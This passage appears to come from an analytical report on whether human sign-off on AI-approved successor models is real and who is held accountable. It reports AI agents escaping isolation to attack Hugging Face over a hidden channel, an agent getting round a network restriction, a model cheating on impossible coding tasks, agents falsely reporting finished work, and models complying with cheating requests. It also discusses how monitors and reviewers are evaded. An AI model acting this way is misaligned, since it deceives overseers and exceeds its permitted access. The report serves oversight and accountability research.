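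Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for harmful or suspicious behaviour in the agents' transcripts, the records of what they did. The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. That is one flagged transcript in 2,000. To estimate the share of all activity that people review, Pistillo and colleagues use Anthropic's statement that the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand:

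all transcripts = 100,000 ÷ 0.002 to 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 50 million to 100 million a week

share reviewed by people = 50 ÷ 100 million to 50 ÷ 50 million = 0.00005% to 0.0001%

People therefore review at most about one transcript in a million. This estimate depends on several assumptions, because Anthropic doesn't publish the total. It combines figures from two company documents and assumes that they describe much the same period. The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the calculation counts a brief exchange and a long research session as one transcript each. Pistillo and colleagues' summary gives a more cautious figure of less than 0.01 per cent. OpenAI's reports imply that its monitors pass on between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of the company's internal coding sessions for review.

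These percentages don't show how many problems people miss. AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, so the 50 transcripts are not a random sample, and a good filter might pick out the ones that matter. But Anthropic has said it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps, so outsiders have little basis for judging how good the filter is.

Routine monitoring is also a different task from deciding whether to accept a model. A monitor has to catch an agent's misbehaviour while the agent is still working. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, the monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, a person started looking three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. An acceptance decision concerns one model, comes up far less often and can usually wait. Even if a company's staff see only one transcript in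 a million, a safety officer there could read every page of a successor model's safety case, so the low review rate doesn't show that human acceptance is a formality.

Suppose the safety case an officer is reviewing cites three months of internal use in which monitors found no sabotage. At Anthropic's rates, that claim would rest on at least 650 million transcripts, of which people had reviewed about 650. However carefully the officer studies the claim, she depends on AI systems for nearly all the evidence behind it.

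In some fields this kind of dependence does little harm. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the agents' output full-time. Nobody has to read it, because software can verify a formal proof, but no software can verify that a safety case is good enough.

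### What happens when experts take an agent's advice

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the most relevant recent experiment, a randomised trial in which fifty professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, they had to assess a fictional advisory programme for farms and recommend whether to expand it or end it. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options: how to measure productivity, which comparison to use, which farms to count and how to weight the data.

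For each choice, the researchers randomly picked which option the agent would favour, without telling the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it. The analysts agreed with the agents 86 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if the agents had had no influence. Agreement ranged from 81 per cent on which farms to count to 92 per cent on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report.

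Some analysts stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument. They dropped it in 60 per cent of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6 per cent when the agent agreed with them.

The 86 per cent can be restated to show how much the random assignment mattered. On average, analysts chose an option 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 per cent of the time when the agent favoured its rival:

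shift caused by the agent = 86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

The final recommendation shifted much less. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, against 36 per cent when the agent favoured something else. With roughly 25 analysts in each group, this 18-point shift could easily be due to chance. The researchers attribute the smaller shift to the analysts having, by this stage, numerical results to compare with a fixed threshold, a rise in productivity of 3 to 4 per cent.

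This is mildly encouraging for acceptance decisions, because a company could set its threshold before anyone writes the safety case. But the agents had already influenced the choice of methods behind the numbers that the analysts compared with the threshold. Similarly, a safety officer who holds the successor to a strict standard may still be relying on the agents' choice of tests.

The trial measured how much agents influenced analysts' choices, not how often analysts made mistakes. Both options were reasonable each time, so an analyst lost nothing by agreeing with the agent. Only 3 of the 50 analysts who worked with an agent made a serious error of method, compared with 6 of the 11 who chose to work without one, but those 11 had less experience on average, so the groups aren't comparable. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences and used only one task. The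 86 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a safety officer would sign a bad case, but it does show that an agent can largely determine a decision even when experts have full authority over it.

The analysts' later written answers are more worrying for accountability. In at least one answer, 77 per cent of them reused the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from. Of those who completed the final questionnaire, 52 per cent thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, yet the agents had influenced them about as much as they had influenced the others. A safety officer could therefore give an inquiry fluent and sincere reasons that she had absorbed from the AI reviewer, so her ability to explain an approval is weaker evidence that she examined the case than it appears.

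Experience may not protect her either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people is a very small group, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best experts are the safest to pair with a machine. The same page describes another experiment in which estate agents relied on manipulated asking prices as heavily as students did, but largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

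If people often defer without noticing, a law that requires a human signature could do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms by making them look supervised. For example, a regulator might forbid an AI reviewer from accepting models alone but allow it to do so if an officer signs afterwards. If the officer signs everything, the company accepts exactly as many unsafe models as it would with the AI alone, while the public believes that somebody is checking.

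Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and that the public should then review the justification. His argument shows why a law shouldn't treat a human signature as a safeguard until somebody has tested whether it works. However, he was writing about government agencies, and he doesn't show that removing the human would make a bad algorithm any better.

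### Errors that a careful reader would miss

Reading the safety case properly may not be enough to judge it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce alignment research that looks convincing and survives extensive human review but is badly wrong. They assume that the agents are trying to do the job, not deliberately sabotaging it.

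Their argument starts from tasks they call fuzzy and hard to supervise, which have no clear standard of success and whose answers people judge with systematic errors. Alignment research is full of such tasks because researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious damage and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results show about the powerful model. Agents that learn from human ratings of these judgements will learn the raters' mistakes.

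Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that survive it tend to be the ones people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make and that a reviewer might never think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being examined that it is in a test. Some future arguments may be beyond human understanding.

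Other errors arise when someone combines results that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming but share an assumption that nobody has noticed. To put invented numbers on this, suppose each paper's method would wrongly clear a scheming model half the time. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all ten clear it is:

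0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false, and that all ten methods clear any model if it is. The chance becomes:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 10.1%

The danger is about a hundred times greater, but an officer who read all ten papers might find nothing wrong with any of them. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more papers than people can compare.

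In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on this, because an overconfident assessment may lead a company to use a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Their evidence that agents already make such errors comes mostly from cases that people caught. In tests on impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time. The number of errors people miss is much harder to measure, and the claim that AI-produced research would be worse than human research after review is still a prediction.

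If the prediction is right, an examined approval can be a real human judgement and still offer little protection. That isn't a reason to prefer AI approval, since an AI reviewer with the same training as the agents that wrote the case would probably share their blind spots. It is a reason for a company to change what the officer reads. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents distil a large body of research into a few new results that people can check thoroughly. They would score the distillation by how well another agent could use it to predict the conclusions of the original research. They also mention review tools that make agents point out their most important decisions, though they expect that better tools alone won't be enough.

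### Making an officer's understanding assessable

A safety case used to be reasonable evidence that somebody understood the system, because people had to understand it to write the case. AI agents can now write a coherent case that no person understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose that the decision-maker should make a separate claim, open to challenge, that she herself understands enough to make the decision.

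The officer must decide whether to let the successor help build the next model. She has to understand four things, called objects, and the questions in the table apply each of them to her case.

| Object | What it covers | A question for the safety officer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety justification | The claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe | If the alignment tests counted for nothing, what would be left of the case? |
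| System in context | The system and the setting where it will work | Which parts of the next model's training could the successor change? |
| Decision in frame | What the decision is for and what follows if it is wrong | How would the company discover a mistake, and could it undo the damage? |
| Frame selection | Why this is the decision to make, instead of some alternative | Why not start the successor on work that people can check? |

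An officer might understand the successor and its safety case perfectly and still answer the wrong question if the decision was framed badly, for example because nobody had considered waiting a month.

For each object, she has to show that she can **reason** from the evidence to the main claims, **explain** the case in her own words, **predict** how it would change if some evidence became weaker, **challenge** it with plausible objections, and **revise** it by describing what would have to change for it to support the decision. For each of the 20 combinations of object and capability, she states whether she can defend the point herself or is deferring to someone else. If she defers, she must justify it.

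She also keeps a register of what she doesn't understand. Each entry records how well she understands the point and whether her decision depends on it. If she doesn't know how a measurement works but only its result matters to the decision, she can note the gap and move on. If the decision depends on a point she doesn't understand, she has to learn it, justify relying on someone who understands it, or decline to decide.

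The register would be the most useful part of the method for the successor. The officer probably can't tell whether the model recognised the tests, and if it did, most of the safety case is worthless. Writing this down wouldn't reveal the flaw, but it would stop her from treating the test results as settled. She would have to ask for better tests, explain why she trusts someone else's judgement about them, or refuse to sign. An officer who had signed without reading could not honestly complete the entry.

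The officer could ask an AI system to fill in the register for her. Barrett and colleagues anticipate a similar problem and suggest tests that create deliberate friction. The officer might have to defend the case without automated help, or respond to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw. These tests would be better than a written explanation at revealing that her reasons came from an AI, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial had little trouble writing explanations.

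Deference is the method's main weakness for this purpose. Barrett and colleagues note that a chief executive may defer to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open how the chief executive could show that relying on this chain is justified. When AI agents have written the safety case, the engineers may be deferring to the agents, in which case no person in the chain would have understood the point directly.

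Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios. In the main one, four people spent 12 weeks playing the experts and the decision-maker at RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They concluded that the case for using the agent was too weak as first framed, so they added safeguards and narrowed the decision to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Writing the statements of understanding also made team members admit gaps in their knowledge of a case they had worked on.

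The other scenario was a stress test based on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to see how the method works under extreme stakes and uncertainty. The team only sketched how the method would apply.

Neither trial involved a real decision. More importantly, the team devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but never ran them on anyone. Nobody yet knows whether such tests can distinguish an officer who has studied a case from one who has skimmed a good summary, or whether officers who pass make better decisions. One of the researchers, Robin Bloomfield, developed the underlying method, so an independent trial would be useful. The RobotCorp exercise took three months and still left out parts of the analysis, which suggests that companies would be tempted to shorten it.

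### Testing the approvers

Pistillo and colleagues propose a simpler way to find out whether approvals are real, as part of a standard for what companies would report to government or publish. Each company would list the go/no-go decisions it reserves for people. It would insert flawed AI proposals among the real ones and report what share of them its staff overrode. It would also describe every time an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway.

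Nobody can identify a breach until the company has listed which decisions are reserved for humans. Besides deployments and training runs, the list might include shutting agents down. Breach reports would cover agents that get round these limits, as has already happened with other restrictions. They would not cover nominal approvals, where the right person signed without judging the decision, and only the flawed proposals could reveal those.

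Other industries already use similar tests. American airport security shows staff images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results only the regulator knows. Apollo has planted failures in real agents' work to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

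Acceptance decisions are harder to test this way than luggage screening. A screener sees so many bags that a false image is hard to anticipate. An officer who handles only a few safety cases a year would quickly suspect a planted one, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people behave differently when they suspect a test. A convincing false safety case would also take a lot of work to write. Planting a single flaw in a real case would take less work and be harder to spot, but somebody would have to remove the flaw before the decision took effect.

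The share of flawed proposals that officers override can mislead by itself, because an officer who refused everything would score 100 per cent. The company would also have to include sound proposals and sometimes give the officer a wrong AI recommendation. The table shows what different officers would do.

| Test proposal | AI recommendation | Officer who follows the AI | Officer who refuses everything | Officer who judges the case |
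|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Accept | Accepts | Refuses | Usually refuses |
| Sound | Accept | Accepts | Refuses | Usually accepts |
| Sound | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses | Usually accepts |

The best evidence of real approval would be the pattern in the last column, where decisions follow the quality of the proposal even when the recommendation is wrong. The recommendation may still have some influence, and it should if the AI reviewer is usually right, because it is then evidence about the proposal. But if decisions followed the recommendation as strongly as the analysts' choices did in Anthropic's trial, including on proposals with clear flaws, the approvals would be largely nominal, even if the officers believed they were exercising their own judgement.

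A handful of tests would prove little. If an officer catches all of *n* planted flaws, the lowest catch rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is the *q* for which:

*qⁿ* = 0.05

This gives 74 per cent for 10 flaws and 86 per cent for 20, and a company would need a perfect score on about 59 to claim 95 per cent. No single officer could face that many in a year without noticing the test, so the company would have to pool results across officers and smaller decisions, which could hide one careless officer among several careful ones.

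Someone outside the company would also have to check the results, since a company can get a good score by planting obvious flaws. Pistillo and colleagues want independent assessors to examine what companies report, and they show how limited voluntary access can be. In what they call the most extensive independent assessment so far, which covered AI-driven research at Anthropic, most of the decisive evidence was redacted.

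Even a perfect score, honestly earned, would show only that officers read the cases, are willing to refuse, and can catch flaws that somebody knew how to plant. Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that nobody has recognised. Testers could approximate these with completed research whose mistakes came to light only later, and check whether officers who hadn't heard of the outcome found the mistakes.

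A poor score would be easier to interpret. If officers kept accepting flawed proposals because the AI reviewer recommended them, the company could give the officers fewer cases and more time, then test them again. If their scores didn't improve, the company would have to treat the arrangement as AI approval and ask whether the AI reviewer was safe enough to decide without the officers.

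## Whether those who delegate are held to account

Suppose tests show that the company's officers sign whatever the AI reviewer recommends, so the company treats the arrangement as AI approval. If responsibility stays with those who delegate, the directors are responsible for what the AI approves, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will question, blame or penalize them. If courts, regulators and the public usually excuse people who delegate, the directors have less reason to choose a reviewer carefully.

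### Blame after delegation to a person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting people pay to reduce others' earnings. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could split 20 points equally, or take nine, give nine to the second player and leave one each for the other two. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two players could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

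When the first player chose the unfair split, he lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When he delegated and the second player made that choice, the first player lost 1.31 points and the second lost 3.96. Delegating therefore reduced the first player's punishment by about 70 per cent, even though he could have guaranteed a fair split by choosing it himself.

The players seem to have understood this. Only 17 per cent of first players delegated when the receivers could not punish, compared with 56 per cent when they could. Delegating also earned the most, an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, the pattern of punishment did not change with practice, while the share of first players who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

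Bartling and Fischbacher propose that receivers blame each player according to how far his move raised the chance of the unfair split. Let α be the share of first players who choose the unfair split themselves, δ the share who delegate, and β the share of second players who then choose it. Before anyone moves, the chance of an unfair split is:

*p* = α + δβ

If the first player delegates and the second is unfair, the first player's share of the responsibility is:

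(β − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

In the experiment these figures were about 0.17, 0.56 and 0.40, so *p* was 0.39 and the delegator's share was roughly 2 per cent. (Strictly, the formula uses what the receivers believed about the other players, which may have differed from what the players did.) The receivers gave the delegator about 25 per cent of the punishment, which is more than his effect on the odds would justify, but far less than he would get from someone who thinks that delegators keep all their responsibility.

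In another version, the first player could delegate only to a die, which chose the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. A die can't be blamed, and on the proposed measure the delegator should have taken all the blame. He took most of it, but he lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair split directly, so he still avoided about a third of the punishment.

How much people blame the directors therefore depends largely on whether they see the AI reviewer as a second player or as a die. A reviewer that weighs evidence and writes out its reasons may look like someone making a choice, and people would then blame the directors less than if they saw it as a tool. An important difference from the experiment is that its delegators shared in the profit from a selfish choice, whereas directors who install a reviewer presumably don't want it to accept a dangerous model.

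Blame can shift to someone who has no real power. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) let first players delegate to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair splits. Receivers punished this intermediary more than they did when the first player chose an unfair split directly, and first players who used an intermediary lost less. The effect disappeared when the intermediary could only trigger a random draw. A safety officer with more files than she can read is in some ways like the intermediary with two bad options, because she formally has a choice. If her company accepts a dangerous model, she may draw blame away from the managers who overloaded her.

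The evidence suggests that an executive can gain by delegating a decision, but probably not by delegating its announcement. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott let decision-makers use a spokesperson to announce their decisions. When there was room to shift the blame, receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for an unfair decision if the spokesperson announced it, apparently because of how spokespeople phrased it.

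### Blame after delegation to a machine

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested delegation to an algorithm when the possible harm came from an honest mistake instead of a selfish choice. Each of 149 participants at a German university solved ten picture puzzles, then decided whether a stranger's bonus should depend on their own answers or on an agent's. For 76 of them the agent was another participant, and for the other 73 it was an algorithm that made mistakes at the same rate as the people in the room. The stranger got the bonus only if the answer to one randomly chosen puzzle was right. Strangers could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 units (four euros).

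After a failure, strangers still gave a small reward on average. In the human group, deciders who relied on their own wrong answer got 7.29 units and those who had delegated to a person got 8.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the machine group, deciders who relied on their own wrong answer got 8.53 units and those who had delegated to a machine got 12.96, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Delegators lost no credit for good outcomes, whether they had used a person or a machine.

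Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. Their evidence for that comparison is weaker than it looks, because a significant result beside a non-significant one doesn't establish that the two differ. The direct comparison can be estimated from their published figures:

difference between the two effects = (12.96 − 8.53) − (8.26 − 7.29) = 3.46 units, with a standard error of about 2.7

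If strangers treated machines and people alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five. Feier and colleagues say their experiment is a reason to look further, and it supports little beyond that.

It also found little sign that participants delegated strategically. They delegated to the algorithm 56 per cent of the time and to a person 46 per cent, a difference that again could be due to chance, and they delegated mainly when they expected to have done badly on the puzzles. Delegating to a person brought much leniency in Zurich but none in the German study, perhaps because the strangers in the German study could adjust only the delegator's pay, while the receivers in Zurich had a second person to punish. Directors who hand decisions to an AI reviewer would be in a position closer to that of the German delegators, since nobody can dock the reviewer's pay.

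When a person acts on advice from an AI system, how severely others punish them seems to depend more on what the advice said than on whether it came from an AI or a human. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let evaluators spend money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly after AI advice, human advice or no advice. Evaluators held people more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human, but punished them no differently. They punished selfish people less if an adviser had encouraged selfishness, and more if an adviser had encouraged kindness, than if there had been no advice.

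If forums treat approvals the same way, an officer who follows the AI reviewer's bad recommendation to accept a model will face milder consequences than one who accepts the same model on her own judgement, and one who overrides the reviewer's refusal will face the harshest. Treating the override most harshly is sensible enough, but leniency towards an officer who follows a recommendation to accept gives her another reason to approve the model.

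Perceived roles also affect blame. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a human and an AI system that were both involved in hacking. When both had moderate freedom, participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking. When an AI reviewer accepts a model, people may likewise focus on the reviewer and pay less attention to a vote the board took months earlier.

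### What delegators ask for

Even if nobody escapes blame by using a machine, the hope of being able to plead ignorance may change what people ask it to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this. In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could cheat by overstating them. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a simple program, using one of three ways to instruct it:

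| How the participant gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No delegation; reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The less precisely people had to say what they wanted, the more they cheated. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to cheating feeling less wrong when someone can turn a dial towards profit instead of writing "report a six when the die shows a two". Part of the drop in the last row may come from how the researchers counted honesty, because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, qualified as honest. But the main results also held when the researchers measured the size of the overstatement.

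A board writes a reviewer's instructions in a similar way. Directors who would never vote to accept a model with misleading alignment tests might vote for a reviewer whose goal was to "approve models without unnecessary delay", and could later say truthfully that they hadn't asked for a weak review. A policy that lists the grounds on which the reviewer must refuse makes it harder for them to do this. An investigator can also compare the policy with the outcome.

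In later experiments, participants wrote their requests in ordinary language. When asked to cheat outright, human agents complied with about 25 to 40 per cent of requests, even though refusing cost them money, while AI models complied with roughly 60 to 95 per cent, depending on the task. An explicit prohibition at the end of the request reduced the models' compliance most. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a board that replaces its safety officer with an AI reviewer loses a person who might have refused its instructions.

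Köbis and colleagues found no difference in the die-rolling task between what people asked of machines and of humans when they instructed both in ordinary language, and only a small difference in a tax-evasion task. So the danger seems to come mainly from vague instructions and an obedient agent, and only partly from the agent being a machine.

### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 paper that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on a human operator who had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her version, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers instead. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators'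 mistakes, but a light on their panel had led them to think that a stuck-open valve was shut.

Elish worked from case histories, which show that this happens but not how often. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. Across four studies, about 1,800 participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. One member was an employee, and the other was either another employee or an AI system. Nothing in the description indicated which member had caused the mistake.

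Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when asked to imagine being the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that the AI has less autonomy, so its human teammate must have exercised the judgement. The researchers didn't preregister the studies, and every story concerned bank loans. The studies also measured how participants divided responsibility within the team, not whether they would have preferred to blame the managers who put the AI there.

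In the study by Feier and colleagues, the delegator handed over the task and stepped back, while Nyilasy's employee stayed and worked with the machine, so the two results need not conflict. If both findings hold up, directors who install an AI reviewer may be blamed somewhat less, and an officer who works beside it may be blamed more.

### Tempe and the 737 MAX

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It relied on the human operator to react but gave her no alert. Some months earlier, it had cut the number of operators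 in each car from two to one.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television programme on her phone. She could have braked, so she doesn't fit Elish's description perfectly. The investigators named her inattention as the immediate cause, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures, its supervision of operators, and Arizona's oversight of testing. Uber had designed a job that consisted almost entirely of watching a machine that rarely required intervention, which people are bad at doing.

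The Boeing 737 MAX is closer to an acceptance decision, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying that the aircraft was safe, under a programme authorised by Congress. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It later made the software more powerful, and some of the FAA staff responsible for judging the aircraft didn't learn of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

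The consequences varied greatly.

| Party | Part in the harm | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rafaela Vasquez | Failed to watch the road | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; three years' probation |
| Uber | Disabled the emergency braking and relied on one operator | Settled with Herzberg's relatives; prosecutors found no basis for a criminal charge |
| Arizona | Supervised road tests lightly | Criticism from federal investigators |
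| Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot | Dealt with the FAA over pilot training for the MAX | Stood trial for fraud; a jury acquitted him in 2022 |
| Boeing | Designed MCAS and did much of the certification work | Agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, mostly compensation to airlines; a later agreement spared it a trial |
| Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive | Led the company during certification and both crashes | Lost his job but left with about $62 million; later paid $1 million over statements to investors |
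| Boeing's directors | Had no board committee responsible for aircraft safety | Shareholders' lawsuit settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid |
| The FAA | Delegated much of the work | Congress tightened the rules in 2020; prosecutors charged no official |

In each case prosecutors charged only one individual, an employee well below the people who had designed the arrangement, which fits Elish's claim. But the delegators did face consequences. Boeing paid a great deal of money, its chief executive lost his job, and Congress changed the law. These consequences fell mostly on the organisations rather than on the individuals who had chosen to delegate.

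The shareholders' lawsuit is the part of the story most relevant to a board that adopts AI approval. In 2021 a Delaware court let the case go ahead because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the directors made no serious effort to monitor the safety of Boeing's aircraft. A board that installed an AI reviewer and never asked how often it was wrong might face a similar claim. But the law treats the loss as the company's, not the passengers', and when insurers pay, the directors lose very little.

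Two famous disasters are a small and unrepresentative sample, and delegations that ended quietly leave no court records. The public also sometimes directs its anger at people who weren't responsible. Feier and colleagues note that after Herzberg's death, people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection with the crash.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

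The most prominent AI incident of 2026 is a more recent test of how forums respond, though it bears on AI approval only indirectly because no AI system had accepted a model. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

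Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It published its technical report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, alongside reports by METR and Redwood Research. This was quick for a corporate disaster, and OpenAI went further than most companies do by letting outsiders investigate and publish. But OpenAI engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, about three months before the report, and somebody could have asked for an explanation then.

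OpenAI imposed the early consequences on itself. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it began rewriting its safety rules. After an agent got round a network restriction on 20 September, it said it would pause most other training and testing of its most capable models with tools. The pauses were expensive, but OpenAI could decide when to end them.

Outside bodies moved more slowly. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. At the end of that month an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry, but Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. To hold those who delegated to account, investigators would have to ask who approved an evaluation with so many agents, who judged the isolation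 good enough, and who decided in May that the odd traffic could wait.

### Finding the delegator from outside

Those questions can be answered only if someone was assigned the job. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried to find out from public documents who controls what at an AI company. They combined the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with model documentation, risk reports and legislation to describe a generic developer that uses AI agents to write its code. They then used a systems-engineering method to examine who operates each control, what they may do and how they learn whether it worked.

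The exercise produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four controls had no publicly named person or body to carry them out:

- keeping the policy on agents' access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising the results each quarter;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model;
- reporting incidents.

Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have people responsible for these jobs but not publish their names. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, California law requires the catastrophic-risk assessments and their quarterly summaries, so an outsider can know that the duty exists without knowing who is responsible for it.

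Not knowing who wrote a rule may matter even more when decisions are delegated. The documents describe four mechanisms that restrict agents: access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of security properties and sandboxes, which are closed environments for running code. They don't identify who writes the policy that each mechanism enforces. AI approval could have the same gap. Everyone would know that the AI reviewer accepted the successor because its safety case covered the required topics, but an investigator outside the company might not be able to find out who wrote the list of topics or who later shortened it.

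The documents also name a role that can allow a model into temporary use before its audit is complete, but no role that can withdraw it. If that reflects practice, a company could identify who allowed a model into use but have nobody accountable for keeping it there.

The study describes a composite developer, so its findings don't apply equally to every company. Anthropic's policy says who normally makes its final decisions, so an outsider could identify the formal decision-maker for those acceptances. The outsider couldn't necessarily identify who set up an AI system that the decision-maker relied on.

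AI agents can make it even harder to establish who ordered an action and what was done. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead AI agents that had email accounts, stored files and control of a computer. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and several reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The person who set up an agent may therefore not be the person who gave the order, and investigators who rely on the agent's own account may get the facts wrong. Ordinary company systems may do better, since these agents had few restrictions and the researchers were looking for failures. Even so, a log that the agents can't alter would be much safer evidence.

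### What current rules demand

Laws could close some of these gaps by specifying who is accountable, to whom, and what penalties they face. Lawmakers in Europe and North America have written rules for the developers of the largest models, and companies have voluntarily agreed to other rules.

| Rule | Who bears the duty | Who can demand an account | Penalty | AI approval forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
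| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025 | Developers that choose to seek certification | Private certifying bodies, which the attorney general would designate | Loss of certification and its legal protection | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A new state office; attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
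| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | AI Office | None of its own; signatories use it to show that they obey the Act | No, but managers must have defined responsibilities |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor and a board committee | None in law | Not in the terms reported |

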